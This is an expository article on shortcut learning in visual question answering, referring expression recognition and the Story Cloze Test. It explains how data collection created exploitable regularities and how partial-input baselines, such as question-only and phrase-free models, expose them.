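# Shortcut learning in visual question answering, referring expressions and story endings

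## The three tasks and what counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model scores well on a test by using a regularity in the test's data, without doing what the designers meant to measure. Much of the early evidence comes from three tasks: answering questions about images, finding the object that a phrase refers to, and choosing the right ending for a short story. The designers of each task hoped that a high score would indicate understanding of a scene or a chain of events. A decade of experiments has examined how far it does.

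Most of the models in these experiments are trained by supervised learning. A researcher collects a training set of examples, each pairing an input with the correct output, or label. For instance, the input might be a photograph and a question, and the label the answer. The model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values. A formula called the loss measures how far the model's output is from the label, and training changes the values gradually to reduce the average loss on the training set. This procedure doesn't specify how the model should get from the input to the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, gives the example of a model that has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The model receives pictures and labels, but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird.

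After training, the researcher measures the model on a test set of examples that were not used in training. Usually the researcher creates the training and test sets by randomly splitting a single pool, so the test examples are new to the model but of the same kind as the training examples. This is called an in-distribution test. Test data are out-of-distribution when they come from a different process, such as other photographers, other writers or a deliberate re-sorting of the examples.

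### Task formats and scores

Visual question answering (VQA) took its standard form when Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, released the dataset that now goes by the name VQA v1. The model gets a picture and a free-form question, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", and has to produce the answer, which is a single word about nine times in ten. People do not always agree on the word. One writes "white" where another writes "tan". The designers therefore collected answers from ten people for every question and scored a model's answer by the number *n* of people who had given exactly the same one:

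$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right)$$

The official score averages this quantity over the ten ways of leaving one person out, to keep machine scores comparable with human ones. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) gives the full calculation. The averaging changes the values slightly, so an answer that matches one person scores 0.3, two people 0.6, three people 0.9, and four or more 1.

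A VQA score can therefore differ from the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a question that splits the ten people evenly, "yes" and "no" both earn full marks. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) points this out, and notes that a program that answers "yes" to every yes/no question scores about 71% on them, although "yes" is the majority answer for only 58%. Across all questions, always answering "yes" scored 29.66% in the tests of Agrawal and colleagues. People who saw the picture scored 83.30%, and people who guessed from the question alone scored 40.81%. A newer survey, *Visual question answering* (2025), still lists the VQA score among the common measures.

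In referring expression recognition, the model is given a description of an object and has to find that object in a picture. *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset Google-Ref, which most later work calls RefCOCOg. In one of the paper's pictures, "the man who is touching his head" fits only one person, while "the man wearing blue" would be ambiguous. Every target appears with one to three other objects of the same type, called distractors, so that recognising the type alone should not be enough to find it.

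The model answers by drawing a rectangle, or bounding box, around the object. Its box will rarely coincide with the true one to the pixel, so the score needs a tolerance. Intersection over union (IoU) supplies it. For a predicted box *A* and a true box *B* it is the area that the two share, divided by the area that they cover between them:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The value is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Mao and colleagues count a prediction as correct when the value exceeds 0.5, which for two boxes of equal size means that they share more than two thirds of their area. In many experiments the model doesn't have to draw a box. It is given the true boxes of all the annotated objects in the picture and only has to choose among them. *Visual Referring Expression Recognition* (Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2018) uses this setup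 and reports precision@k, the share of test examples for which the target is among the model's *k* highest-ranked boxes. At *k* = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. A larger *k* makes the test easier, so scores have to be compared with a higher chance baseline. In the paper's tests, a random ranking had the target in first place 20.4% of the time, in the top two 40.3% and in the top three 55.7%.

The Story Cloze Test has the simplest format. In *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) give a system four sentences of a story and two candidates for the fifth. In one story Jim gets a credit card at college, has no job, buys everything on the card, graduates $10,000 in debt and realises how foolish this was. He either makes a plan to repay the debt or opens another credit card. The score is the share of stories where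 the system picks the right ending, so guessing scores 50%. Always picking the first ending scored 51.3% on the test set. People score 100% because the designers kept only cases on which their human raters had agreed.

This benchmark's large training corpus, about 50,000 stories at first release, contains real endings but no wrong ones, so a classifier cannot be trained directly on it to tell them apart. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018) reports that many systems ignored the corpus and trained on the validation set, the smaller labelled set that the designers had provided for tuning. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) add in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* that people wrote the corpus endings as part of whole stories, but wrote the right endings in the validation and test sets to finish someone else's story. Strictly, then, the test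 is in-distribution only for systems trained on the validation set.

Mostafazadeh and colleagues thought it "safe to say" that any model that does well on the test shows some level of deeper story understanding. Readers could easily make much the same inference from score to ability on the other two benchmarks.

### Rules that the test cannot tell apart

A toy case is the easiest way to see what could go wrong with that step. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network, with three fully connected layers, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer matched category, it fell to random guessing, because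 it had learned where the stars and moons were rather than what they looked like.

Any trained model carries out some decision rule, a mapping from every possible input to an output. Geirhos and colleagues arrange these rules in nested sets, each smaller than the one before:

- All possible rules. Most are useless, such as "say *star* if the picture contains a white pixel", since the moons contain white pixels too.
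- Rules that give the right output on the training set. A table that stores every training picture with its label belongs here, though it has nothing to offer on a new picture.
- Rules that also pass an in-distribution test. In the toy case there are at least three: judge by shape, judge by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
- Rules that also pass out-of-distribution tests. Of those three, only shape survives a change of position and a change of size.

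The intended rule, here judging by shape, is the way of solving the task that the designers meant to test. A shortcut is a decision rule, such as judging by position, that works on data like the training data but fails when a regularity of the dataset no longer holds. That regularity, here the tie between position and category, is a property of the data called a dataset bias. It comes from the way someone selected or produced the data, and a model that uses it to predict the label without the intended rule is taking a shortcut.

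A held-out test set cannot separate the shortcut from the intended rule, and the reason is plain arithmetic. Two rules can differ in accuracy only through the inputs on which they give different outputs. If *D* is the distribution that supplies both the training and the test examples, and *f* and *g* are two rules, then

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_D(g)| \le P_D\big(f(x) \ne g(x)\big)$$

In the toy case the right-hand side is zero because shape and position agree on every picture that *D* can produce, so using ten times as many test pictures would change nothing. The training data also give no reason to prefer shape, even though it seems the obvious choice to people. *Shortcuts* (2020), an essay in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, emphasizes this point.

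Real regularities are looser than this. If one holds in 80% of the examples, a model that always follows it scores 80%. A model that applies the intended rule but makes a mistake on every fifth example also scores 80%, and a model that mixes the two might as well, so the score alone cannot distinguish them. A score well above 80% would show that the model uses more than this one regularity, but it could be using another that nobody has noticed.

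Out-of-distribution tests also have limits. Passing such a test rules out only shortcuts that depend on a regularity the test breaks. For example, a test with randomised sizes would expose a network that counts white pixels, but not one that uses the position rule. A model may also fail because the new data is harder, even if it doesn't use a shortcut.

There is still no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three families of definition in use. The first, which Geirhos and colleagues use, defines a shortcut by failure under a change of distribution, the second by the absence of a causal link between feature and label, and the third by how easily tiny adversarial changes to the input disrupt the feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the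 input into a core part and a spurious part, and requires that the spurious part carry information about the target beyond what the core part gives during training, and none in deployment. Taken literally, this would exclude the network that sorted stars and moons by position, because shape already determines the category and position adds no information even in the training set. The definition suits tasks in which the intended features leave some doubt about the label, while the definition by failure under changed data also covers tasks in which they leave none.

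Li and colleagues propose a measure of how much a model relies on a shortcut, which a single accuracy figure hides. For example, a model that should classify coloured digits by digit might use colour instead. The measure uses two sets of picture pairs. In the first, the two pictures show the same digit class in different colours, and in the second, they show different digit classes in the same colour. For each set, the measure takes how often the model gives both pictures the same output and subtracts how often their true labels match. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two results. A model that uses only colour gives different outputs within each pair in the first set and the same output within each pair in the second, so its bias is 1 when the digit class determines the label.

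### Overfitting, noisy labels and background knowledge

Three other things resemble shortcuts and are worth keeping apart from them.

An overfitted model has learned details of its training examples that do not recur, so it does badly on any new example, including those from the same source. The ordinary held-out test catches this, but a model that relies on a shortcut passes it. More data of the same kind usually reduces overfitting, but it does not remove a shortcut because it repeats the regularity the shortcut depends on.

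Label noise means wrong or inconsistent labels. Large networks can fit even random labels without error, as Li and colleagues note from earlier work, but this memorization doesn't help on new examples. Noise mostly lowers the best achievable score. Part of the gap between 100% and the human accuracy of 83.30% on VQA v1 comes from inconsistent labels, as when one person writes "happy", another writes "joyful", and the exact match fails. Such inconsistency gives no advantage to a model that ignores the picture. Noise is harder to distinguish from a shortcut when annotators' errors follow a pattern, because a model can learn a mistake that always accompanies the same wording.

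It is hard to decide whether relying on background knowledge counts as a shortcut. Bananas are mostly yellow, and a person who answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana in deep shadow is not cheating. In VQA, some answers tend to follow some questions whatever the image shows. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, trace these language priors to two sources, the structure of the world and bias in language. The first source became apparent when they asked workers to find, for a given question, a similar picture with a different answer. Workers often could not do this for the colour of a banana, and the researchers doubted that their image collection held any picture where the answer to "is the woman flying?" was not "no". Other priors come from how the questions were written. People who look at a picture while they think up questions tend to ask about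 a clock tower when they can see one, so "yes" becomes the safe answer for reasons that have little to do with how common clock towers are.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling has introduced, and holds that a model can build a shortcut on either. Whether relying on a correlation counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Using water in the background to classify birds is a shortcut if the task is to classify them by their features, but not if it is to classify them by habitat.

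In VQA, a model can use the knowledge that bananas are usually yellow, as people do, if it still answers "green" when the banana is green. A model that answers "yellow" regardless of the picture has taken a shortcut. Ordinary pictures of bananas can't distinguish the two models, because both answer "yellow". Shortcuts are also hard to identify in story endings, because the task is meant to test everyday knowledge. Mostafazadeh and colleagues give the hypothetical endings "He was mad after he won" and "He was cheerful after he won", which anyone can choose between without reading the story. They wanted such cases to be rare, because knowledge of how people feel about winning is supposed to connect the ending to the earlier events, and here it is enough to choose the ending without them.

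### From a regularity to a claim about a model

To say that a model owes its high score to a shortcut is to make three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The data contain a regularity that predicts the label without the intended rule.
2. A model can learn this regularity from the training set and earn marks with it on the test set.
3. The model with the high score does in fact rely on it.

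Counting can be enough to show that a regularity exists. To show that a model can exploit it, researchers commonly train a partial-input baseline, a model denied part of the input that the task supposedly requires, and check whether it beats chance. Beating chance shows both that the regularity exists and that a model can exploit it. If the baseline fails, the dataset may still contain shortcuts that depend on the full input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this with examples from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, supports or contradicts another, the hypothesis. In several training pairs, the premise mentions a camera and the hypothesis describes a crying child, and all of these pairs are labeled "contradiction". A model could learn to predict the label from that combination, but a model that sees only the hypothesis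 could not.

Arguments most often go beyond their evidence when they make claims about the high-scoring model. A partial-input baseline is a different model trained on different input, so its success doesn't establish what the full model does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this, also in natural language inference, in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. On one standard dataset, a model that saw only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, and the same kind of model with both sentences was right 91% of the time. They then took examples that a weak model (one without the context, or one that only counted words and short phrases) had got right, and edited the context to change the correct label without changing the target sentence. A full model that relied on the target sentence alone would have kept its old answer. On most kinds of edit,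 the full model gave the new, correct label more than 75% of the time, though it did so only 42% of the time when the label changed from "neutral" to "entailment".

That result comes from one model on one family of datasets, and it does not hold everywhere. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced part of the input with the same part of a random other example, across ten datasets that included the 2017 version of VQA. They found that reliance on partial input depended mainly on the dataset, so neither answer is safe to assume. Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a model with a high-level ability as long as a shortcut would explain its results equally well. This is a sensible rule about the burden of proof. If a crude baseline matches a model's score, that is reason enough not to say the model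 understands, but it does not show that the model works as the baseline does. Showing that requires changing the full model's input, or testing the model where the regularity no longer holds, and checking whether its answers go wrong in the way they would if it relied on the shortcut.

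## Regularities in the datasets and how data collection produced them

Researchers have looked for dataset biases in all three tasks by counting patterns in the labeled data, which doesn't require training a model. The counts are easiest to understand alongside the collection procedures, because each regularity results from a particular decision about what the workers saw, which objects counted as targets or what a writer had to produce.

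### Answers that follow the first words of the question

Agrawal and colleagues built VQA v1 on 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each picture, three workers each wrote one question while looking at the picture and any earlier questions about it. The researchers told workers to stump a smart robot that could recognise objects, scenes and facial expressions, and to ask questions that required the picture to answer. In pilot studies, they had also tried a toddler and an alien as the imagined opponent, but the robot led to the most interesting questions.

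This produced 614,163 questions about photographs. About 38% of them have a yes/no answer and 12% have a number. The answers include more than 23,000 different single words, but the 1,000 most frequent answers make up 83% of the total. Which answer is likely depends heavily on how the question begins, as Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) in *Yin and Yang* and later Goyal and colleagues found when they grouped questions by their opening words:

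| Question begins | Most common answer | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| What sport is | tennis | 41% |
| How many | 2 | 39% |
| What color are the | white | 23% |
| Is there a clock | yes | 98% |
| Is the man standing | no | 69% |
| Do you see a | yes | 87% |

The last figure is a VQA score, not a share of questions. Agrawal and colleagues report a lower figure for "2", 26%, which is its share of all individual answers to number questions.

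A regularity in a dataset does not show that any model uses it. Tennis is the right answer to 41% of the "What sport is" questions, so a model that used the image to answer every question correctly would also answer "tennis" to 41% of them.

It might seem enough to even out the answers, for example by collecting as many questions with the answer "no" as with "yes". Goyal and colleagues explain why this would fail. A model that sees only the question can exploit the link between question and answer, so the distribution that matters is that of the answer *A* given the question *Q*. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, makes the difference visible. The first formula below gives the entropy of the answers overall, and the second gives the average entropy that remains once the question is known:

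$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a), \qquad H(A \mid Q) = \sum_q p(q)\, H(A \mid Q = q)$$

A hypothetical test set might have 200 questions that begin "Is there a clock" and 500 that begin "Is the man standing", with the answer frequencies from the table. "Yes" is right for 196 of the clock questions and 155 of the others, which makes 351 out of 700. The overall entropy is 1.00 bit, the maximum for two answers, so the set looks balanced from the totals alone. Always answering "yes" scores 50%, but answering "yes" to every clock question and "no" to every question about the man gets 196 + 345 = 541 right, or 77%, without looking at the pictures. The entropy is 0.14 bits among the clock questions and 0.89 bits among the others, for a weighted average of 0.68 bits. Knowing the opening words therefore removes about a third of the uncertainty. They would provide no information about the answer only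 if "yes" and "no" were equally common within each group.

Counting answers by a question's opening words can also understate the problem. The rest of the question can only lower the remaining entropy of the answer, but most complete questions occur too rarely for researchers to measure the reduction by counting.

### Visual priming

Much of the imbalance in answers to the yes/no questions arose because the writers asked about things they could see, as they did with the clock-tower questions. Goyal and colleagues call this the visual priming bias and credit Zhang and colleagues with the observation.

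Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 pictures contain a clock tower, and that workers ask whether there is a clock tower in one of every ten pictures that have one and one of every 10,000 that don't. The dataset then has 100 clock-tower questions with the answer "yes" and about ten with the answer "no", so "yes" is right 91% of the time, although only 1% of the pictures contain a tower. Every answer is correct, and the regularity comes entirely from which pictures the workers chose to ask about.

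Priming can also favour "no". Zhang and colleagues grouped the yes/no questions in VQA's companion set of clipart scenes by their first four words. Answering "no" to all 22 questions that begin with "are there leaves on" scores 98%. Many of the scenes contain trees full of leaves, but people asked about leaves only when the tree was bare. For the 61 questions that begin with "is there a fire", answering "yes" scores 97%. The favoured answer depends on whether question writers find a thing's presence or its absence worth asking about.

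Other openings in the clipart set are predictable because of gaps in the clipart library. It contains no rain and no open doors, so the answer to "is it raining?" and "is the door open?" is always "no". The groups are small, but together they help a lookup table that stores the most common training answer for each four-word opening score 75% on the yes/no questions, against 69% for always answering "yes".

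Priming explains why people ask "What sport is" about pictures that show a sport, but it only partly explains the answer "tennis". Which sport the pictures show depends on which photographs are in COCO and which of those prompt the question, and the counts do not separate these two influences.

The instruction to write questions that require the picture could not prevent these regularities. A question such as "Is there a clock tower?" follows the instruction, because a reader needs the picture to be sure of the answer. The answer becomes predictable only from a pattern across many such questions, which no single writer could see.

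Agrawal and colleagues also had people answer the questions without seeing the picture, but this check missed part of the problem too. People scored 68% on yes/no questions and 26% on number questions. Always giving the most common answer for each question type scored 71% and 36%, on a slightly different portion of the test data. The people knew a good deal about the world, but they had never seen the dataset's answer frequencies, which a model learns in training. On the remaining questions, where the answers are more varied, people scored 21% and the most common answers scored 9%.

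*Visual Dialog* (2016) comes close to a controlled test of the priming explanation. Like VQA, it used COCO pictures and Mechanical Turk workers, but the worker asking the questions saw only a one-line caption, while a partner who could see the picture answered. "Yes" made up 47% of the yes/no replies, compared with 61% in VQA by the same paper's count. The drop is in the direction that priming predicts, but its size is harder to interpret because the workers also held a ten-question conversation and were no longer asked to stump a robot.

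*Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue* (2018) reports that even in data collected with the picture hidden, questions and answers are linked strongly enough to yield reasonable answers without the picture. This fits the entropy example, in which answers can be evenly distributed overall but not within each kind of question.

Some current benchmarks use a program instead of question writers to fill in templates with information about each scene, but their questions still have regularities. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, counted the answers in two of these benchmarks. In VSI-Bench, which asks about counts, sizes and positions in videos, "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions. In the CV-Bench questions about which object is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them,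 and a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42. With no question writers to prime, the remaining possible causes are the scenes and the rules for turning them into questions. Any training data from the same generator will have the same regularities, so a model can learn them without seeing the test set.

### Which objects become targets

The main regularity in RefCOCOg is in the choice of objects, and it comes from a rule meant to make the task harder. In ReferIt, an earlier dataset of referring expressions, some pictures held only one object of a given type, so a short phrase was enough to identify it. Mao and colleagues therefore selected an object as a target only if its picture held two to four objects of its type and its box covered at least 5% of the picture. This gave them 54,822 objects in 26,711 COCO pictures.

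To build RefCOCOg, Mao and colleagues had one worker describe a highlighted object and a second click on the object that the description seemed to fit. If the second worker clicked elsewhere, they discarded the description and had another worker write a new one, for up to three rounds. They encouraged rich, natural descriptions, and the 104,560 they kept average 8.4 words. Another group, which built RefCOCO on COCO pictures at about the same time, rewarded workers for being concise under time pressure, and its descriptions average 3.6 words. RefCOCOg is still in use. *LaMER* (2026), a system for the same task, lists 95,010 expressions for 49,822 objects in the current version.

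The click test showed that a description singles out its object, but it could not show which objects were likely targets before anyone read a description. A model can exploit that information when it chooses among the boxes of all the annotated objects in a picture, because those include objects that the selection rule had excluded. In a picture with three suitcases, a backpack and a bench, only a suitcase can be the target, so a model that has learned the rule has one chance in three of guessing correctly without the phrase, instead of one in five. The model can also learn from the size limit, because an object whose box covers less than 5% of the picture is never a target.

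Cirik and colleagues found that, across the whole dataset, 43 of 90 object categories are targets less than 1% of the times they occur. (Mao and colleagues give the number of COCO categories as 80, but about half are affected on either figure.) Object types that seldom appear in groups of two to four hardly ever become targets. A model could therefore rule out many boxes by category alone, without checking how many objects of that type are in the picture.

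The method that Mao and colleagues used for finding objects shows exactly where such knowledge would enter. To rank the regions *R* of an image *I* for a description *S*, they start from Bayes' rule:

$$p(R \mid S, I) \propto p(S \mid R, I)\; p(R \mid I)$$

The first factor measures how well the description suits the region. The second is the probability that someone would describe this region at all, given only the picture. Mao and colleagues treated this probability as equal for all regions, which they thought was approximately true because of how they had built the dataset. They warned, though, that in real applications some objects stand out more than others. Cirik and colleagues' count shows that the probabilities are far from equal when the candidates include every annotated object. A model trained on the dataset can learn the second factor, and Cirik and colleagues suggest this as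 a possible reason why a model given only the picture beat chance in their tests.

The small number of distractors also makes the target easier to guess. *SaFiRe* (2025) reports that pictures in RefCOCOg contain an average of 1.6 distractors of the same category as the target. A single noun in the phrase usually reveals that category. Once a model knows that the target is a suitcase, for example, it can pick a suitcase at random and be right about four times in ten. The other words in the phrase, about seven on average, are needed only for the remaining six cases.

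### Right and wrong endings from the same writer

For the Story Cloze Test, Mostafazadeh and colleagues first had 932 Mechanical Turk workers write five-sentence stories on topics of their choice. The researchers accepted 49,255 stories, which form the ROCStories corpus. They then showed the first four sentences of 13,500 stories to other workers, who each wrote both a right and a wrong ending. Each ending had to mention at least one character from the story and be realistic and sensible when read alone.

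Three more workers rated every story with each of its endings, on a scale from −1 to 1. Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept a case only if all three rated the story 1 with the right ending and 0 with the wrong one. The remaining 3,742 cases, which they divided at random into a validation set and a test set, make up version 1.0 of the test.

The writer of a wrong ending has to produce a sentence that doesn't fit the story but isn't absurd and doesn't introduce new characters. In one story, a student named Karen goes to an exhilarating concert with her new roommate. In the right ending they become good friends, and the wrong ending is "Karen hated her roommate." Writers can meet the conditions quickly by reversing a feeling or an outcome like this, and doing so affects which words they choose.

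Schwartz and colleagues measured the difference, as did Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017) in *Pay Attention to the Ending* and Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*.

| | Right endings | Wrong endings | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 8.75 words | 8.47 words | Schwartz and colleagues |
| Average sentiment (VADER score) | 0.146 | 0.011 | Sharma and colleagues |
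| Way of naming characters | more pronouns | more proper nouns | Sharma and colleagues |
| Frequent only on this side | "great", "new", "found", "out", "!" | "never", "hated", "not", "did", "n't" | Cai and colleagues |

Some of these differences are much more useful than others for picking the right ending. The average gap in length is about a quarter of a word. Sharma and colleagues found it statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but when Cai and colleagues always chose the longer ending, they were right on only 53.2% of the test cases.

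Negation was a more reliable clue to the right ending than sentiment, but it applied to fewer pairs. Choosing the ending with fewer negation words, such as "not" or "never", was right 55.4% of the time overall. This rule applied to only 20.7% of the pairs, since in the others both endings had the same number of such words. If a coin toss settles those, the rule must be right in about 76% of the cases where it applies. Choosing the more positive ending was right 58.7% of the time overall and applied to 65.9% of the pairs, which by the same calculation means it was right in about 63% of the cases where it applied.

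The sentiment result depends on the measuring tool. Sharma and colleagues found a very clear difference with VADER, a rule-based sentiment scorer, but none with Stanford's sentiment analyser, where the averages were 2.04 and 2.02. Cai and colleagues also used a Stanford analyser and did derive a useful rule from it, possibly because they compared the two endings of the same story. Sharma and colleagues compared the average of all right endings with that of all wrong ones, and differences between stories can hide a small effect in such a comparison. They also found no significant difference on two measures of grammatical complexity.

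The word "pizza" is common in wrong endings, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that writers replaced an object in the right ending with the first everyday item that came to mind. Wrong endings were also supposed to make sense on their own, but some did not. Cai and colleagues quote the pair "I practice all the time now" and "I hope I drop the batons", and hardly anyone would need to read the story to choose between them.

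Schwartz and colleagues attribute the differences in style to the writing task. In earlier studies, lies also tended to have fewer pronouns and more negative words than truthful text. They hypothesize that writing an incoherent ending puts people in a different state of mind, but say this needs more work. The narrower claim that the task changes the style has better support, because the same person wrote both endings of each pair. Schwartz and colleagues also compared right endings with the original ones from ROCStories, which are longer, at 11 words, and contain more exclamation marks. Different people wrote these two sets of endings, so some of the differences may come from the writers rather than the task.

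Mostafazadeh and colleagues had one person write both endings to each story, so a system could not succeed by telling two writers apart. But the writer's task still differed between the two endings, because every wrong ending was deliberately written to be wrong. Individual habits may also have survived. One worker wrote 1,461 of the 13,500 cases, and because the split was random, that person's usual ways of writing a wrong ending could appear in both the validation and test sets. The raters could not catch any of this because they saw the endings only as part of whole stories.

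The designers also ran nine baseline systems, most of which scored close to chance. The best, a neural network that matched endings to stories, reached 58.5%, and the others scored between 47.8% and 55.2%. Eight of the nine compared the ending with the story, for instance by counting shared words, so the low scores were weaker evidence than they seemed that shallow methods fail. The two sentiment baselines chose the ending whose mood matched the story or its last sentence, and scored 49.2% and 52.2%. Cai and colleagues later did better by simply choosing the more positive ending.

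Only one baseline used the endings alone. It counted search-engine hits for the main event in each ending, assuming that people write more often about nourishing flowers than about poisoning them, and scored 52.0%. None of the nine systems learned from endings labelled right and wrong, so none could learn how these workers wrote when asked for a wrong ending.

More specific instructions to writers might have reduced these stylistic differences. COPA, an older test of common sense, also offers two alternatives per item, but its designers told the writers to be as brief as possible and to avoid proper names and slang. When Schwartz and colleagues applied their style classifier to COPA, it scored 53.2%, close to chance. COPA has only 1,000 items, which may partly explain the low score.

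## Models trained or tested without part of the input

A partial-input baseline measures how high a model could score using regularities like these, and it can also detect some that nobody has thought to count. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* describes the usual procedure. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, trains a model from scratch on the reduced training set, and tests it on the reduced test set.

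A model that has always received a picture with each question may do badly without one simply because the input is unfamiliar. A model retrained on questions alone has had the chance to learn any clues to the answers that the questions contain. Many tests of large recent models skip this retraining, so they measure how well an existing model guesses rather than how well a model could learn to guess.

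A reduced model's score needs two others for comparison: the score of a guesser and the score of a model with the full input. It is tempting to treat the gap between the reduced and the full model as the amount that the full model relies on the missing input. But the two models may be right on different examples. If the reduced model has accuracy *a* and the full model has accuracy *b*, the share of examples that both get right can lie anywhere in this range:

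$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both right}) \;\le\; \min(a,\, b)$$

With *a* = 48% and *b* = 60%, for instance, the overlap is between 8% and 48%. At 8%, the full model would get right only a sixth of the items that the reduced model gets right.

### Visual questions without the picture

For VQA v1, Goyal and colleagues trained a network on the questions alone and compared it with networks that also received the picture.

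| Model | Input | VQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | none | 27.38 |
| Question-only network | question | 48.21 |
| Network of similar design | question and picture | 54.40 |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | question and picture | 60.36 |

The question-only network scored four fifths as high as the winner. The 12-point gap reflects the winner's more elaborate design and longer list of possible answers as well as its use of the picture. The network of similar design that also received the picture scored only 6 points higher than the question-only network.

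In multiple-choice tests, a model can also exploit the answer options. *Visual7W* (2015) introduced a dataset of four-option questions about COCO pictures, so guessing at random gets 25% right. *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten, 2016) built a simple network for this dataset, which takes a picture, a question and one option and estimates the probability that the three belong together. The network scores every option this way and picks the highest. To remove an input, the paper left out that input's features and retrained the network. *Being Negative but Constructively* (Chao, Hu and Sha, 2017) repeated the experiment with nearly the same network and also had three people answer each of 1,000 of the questions.

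| Input | Network, Jabri and colleagues | Network, Chao and colleagues | People, Chao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | 52.9% | not tested |
| Question and options | 58.5% | 58.2% | 36.4% |
| Picture and options | 63.8% | 62.4% | 75.3% |
| Everything | 67.1% | 65.7% | 88.4% |

When Jabri and colleagues gave their network only the four answer options, it was right more than twice as often as chance. With the image and the options but not the question, it scored 63.8%, higher than the 62.2% scored by the best earlier system in the comparison, which had the full input. They suggest that the leading systems may have been those that best exploited the dataset's biases, or that all the systems of the time may have been too weak for the task and unable to get much past the same score.

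Chao and colleagues traced the result to the way people had written the wrong options. The writers saw the question and the right answer, but not the picture, so many of their options do not fit the picture. For "What animal is running?", a writer might offer a tiger, a lion and a cat as alternatives to a dog. Someone who sees a photograph of a dog in a park can then pick the right answer without reading the question.

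The writers also drew on a different stock of answers. The training set has 69,817 questions and 19,503 distinct right answers. If the wrong options came from the same stock, each of these answers would appear as a wrong option about 10.7 times on average, but the actual figure is 7.2. An option's history therefore gives it away. Chao and colleagues turned this into a rule that needs no neural network. If an option was the right answer *t* times in training and a wrong one *d* times, its score is

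$$\text{score} = \frac{t}{t + d/3}$$

The number of times an option was wrong is divided by three because every question has three wrong options. An option that was right four times and wrong three times scores 0.8, and one that never appeared in training scores 0.5. Choosing the highest-scoring option was right on 48.73% of the test questions, so this regularity alone gives most of the options-only network's accuracy.

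The picture helped more with some kinds of question than others. Jabri and colleagues report that on questions about what someone is doing, the full network scored about 77% and the version without the picture about 63%. The scores were about 57% and 52% on colours, and about 56% and 55% on counting. The picture may have changed individual answers to the counting questions, but it barely improved overall accuracy on them.

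VQA v1 also has a multiple-choice version, whose 18 options Agrawal and colleagues designed more carefully. Besides the right answer, they include guesses from three people who had not seen the picture, the ten most popular answers in the dataset, and some random answers. On this version, Chao and colleagues' network scored 31.2% from the options alone, 58.0% with the question added, and 64.6% with the picture as well. Always choosing "yes", which is an option for every question, scores about 27%, while choosing at random scores 5.6%. Including the popular answers largely prevented the network from exploiting the options alone, but it could still use the question to answer without the picture.

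### Pictures without the phrase

To test referring expression recognition without language, Cirik and colleagues deleted every phrase from the training and test sets of RefCOCOg and retrained a leading network of the time. The network still received the true bounding boxes of all annotated objects and had to rank them. They then built two much simpler networks, which they call sieves, to find out how far crude rules could narrow down the candidates.

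The sieves work in sequence:

1. For every box, an object-detection network supplies a list of visual features. The researchers add five numbers, for the position of the box's edges and for its area relative to the picture.
2. The first sieve multiplies these features by learned weights to give each box a single score, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It filters out unlikely targets without receiving the phrase.
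3. The second sieve turns the phrase into a vector and combines it with the features of each remaining box. Its output is the probability that the object in the box belongs to the same category as the target. The training label for this step is whether the category matches, so nothing in it teaches the sieve to tell the right suitcase from the wrong one.
4. The boxes that pass both sieves are the final candidates.

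The table shows how often the target was among a model's top one, two or three boxes.

| Model | One guess | Two guesses | Three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 20.4% | 40.3% | 55.7% |
| Full network, retrained without the phrase | 41.1% | 73.1% | 88.5% |
| First sieve | 40.1% | 71.2% | 86.6% |
| Both sieves | 48.8% | 84.2% | 95.3% |
| Full network with the phrase | 70.5% | 92.6% | 97.9% |

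With one guess, the network that was not given the phrase was right twice as often as a random ranking. The first sieve did almost as well, although it scores each box from that box's own features and cannot directly count, for example, the suitcases in a picture. It must have succeeded mainly by learning which kinds of object tend to be targets, and perhaps which sizes and positions. This fits the finding that about half of the object categories in the dataset are hardly ever targets.

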